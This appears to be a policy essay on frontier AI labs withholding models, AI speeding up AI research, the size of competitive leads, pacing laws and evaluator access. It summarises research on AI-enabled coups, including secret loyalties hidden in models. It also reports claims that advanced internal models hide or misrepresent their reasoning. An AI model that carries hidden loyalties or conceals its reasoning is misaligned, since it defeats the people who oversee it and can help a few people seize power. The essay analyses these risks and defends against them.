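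Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's own loss record. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Loss is therefore weak evidence for or against the loop. TasteVal and the METR pilot are better evidence that AI helps with research, but each measures a single step, and nobody outside the companies has measured the whole loop.

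### How long a lead lasts

The main objection to the idea that one company could dominate the market is that the leading developers are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

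If a follower is on the same path as the leader but several months behind, though, the leader's advantage is greater when the ability doubles faster. The table uses TasteVal's two doubling times.

| Follower's lag | Leader's advantage, doubling every 14 months | Leader's advantage, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 1.8 times | 16 times |

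The faster rate is uncertain. The 95% range for its doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so a six-month lead could mean anywhere from 2.3 to more than 11 times the ability. The estimate also rests on less than a year of data from public models, and extending it for another year is a guess. Still, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows, so measuring the lag only in months would miss that growth.

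Rapid imitation is a weaker counterargument when a provider keeps its best model than when it sells access to it. Imitators often train on the leading model's answers, which they cannot collect from a model they cannot use. Estimates of how far imitators lag also leave out any time the company used a closed model internally before releasing it. Ideas still spread without the model, because researchers change jobs and publish papers. Pachocki accepted that releasing the loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

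The limited supply of chips may slow the loop more than rivals do. A model that chooses experiments well makes better use of compute but does not supply more. By the formula for IBM, if waiting for experiments takes half of a project and a better model halves the wait, the project goes only a third faster. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, and AI that improves software does little to speed up their construction. Each TasteVal task ran on one chip, so the results do not show how the models would manage the very large experiments on which frontier developers spend most of their compute.

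This bottleneck would limit everyone but favour developers that already have chips. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and its cost by 53%. The range of uncertainty includes no gain, but if the result holds, a company with more chips can use them to improve research judgement as well as to run more experiments.

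Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. This raised the estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone could keep progress accelerating from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it did on their tasks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for developers to hold back the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that includes a limit on AI improving AI. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly stronger model, a developer could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining its next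 model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of these delays for the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research would continue. These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty.

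If Anthropic alone chooses to wait, it gives OpenAI and Google two weeks to catch up, which makes the race a little closer. A law that made every developer wait would leave their order unchanged, but each month of lead would matter less because everyone would improve more slowly.

### From market power to political power

In the 1960s, IBM made three-quarters of computer sales, which gave it money and influence but not the ability to govern. Korinek and Vipra argue that AI companies could gain more power than that. If models could do any mental work a person can do, the market for them would be the whole economy, and a few companies' control of it would probably become an "unprecedented accumulation of power", reaching into politics and society. They describe such ability as speculative but worth preparing for.

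Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, give a fuller argument about how a small group could take over a state. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many people to go along, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them may refuse or tell somebody. AI that outperforms the best people at planning, weapons design and hacking could do much of that work instead. A summary on the website of their research institute, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, names the likeliest plotters as the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and lists three dangers:

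- AI workers could be loyal only to the person at the top of an institution.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.
- A few people could have sole access to the abilities a coup requires.

Withholding models makes the third danger more likely, whatever the provider's reason. The second danger can arise only if nobody outside the provider can inspect the model. Mainframes gave plotters no such opening, because customers wrote the programs and the machines could not replace the people whose cooperation a plotter needed.

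The argument holds only if AI becomes good enough to replace those people, one group gets well ahead or gains sole access, and the rest of society fails to notice or respond. A close race among developers makes a large lead or sole access less likely, and a rival with a nearly equal model could help expose or resist a plot. But the group would not need a lasting monopoly. If a six-month lead comes to mean a fourfold advantage, it might need sole access for only a short time.

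Competition also limits companies more than it limits governments. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, while critics said the agreement left wide room for military use. Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to stop the government from getting a capable model elsewhere, and it would have had more force if other companies had refused too.

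Outside evaluators could reveal some of what providers keep secret. In September METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR worked without pay, had ten business days of access, and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before publication. Outsiders could never learn as much about IBM's laboratories, but METR examined only one model, briefly and on the company's terms.

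Amodei accepts that visits are not enough. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require this of every frontier developer. Embedded evaluators would be better placed than outside testers to see a model that the company has no plans to sell, but they would still need technical means of detecting a hidden loyalty in it. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which makes such loyalties harder to detect.

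A government could use force against a company, and Amodei would let it block dangerous models from internal use as well as from sale. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over the judgements involved. The power to block models is a strong safeguard against a coup by a company's leaders, but it could make a coup by a head of state easier, because the official who decides which models are too dangerous for others might keep access to them. In June 2026, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives were already asking for clear rules in place of case-by-case government decisions about who could use frontier models.

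Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier models with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. This advice conflicts with the reason companies now give for withholding their best models. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that governments might one day have to sacrifice competition for safety. One compromise is to give a few courts, legislatures and independent laboratories supervised use of a model that stays off the market. Each would need enough security to prevent theft of the model, and enough independence that neither the company nor the president could simply cut off its access.
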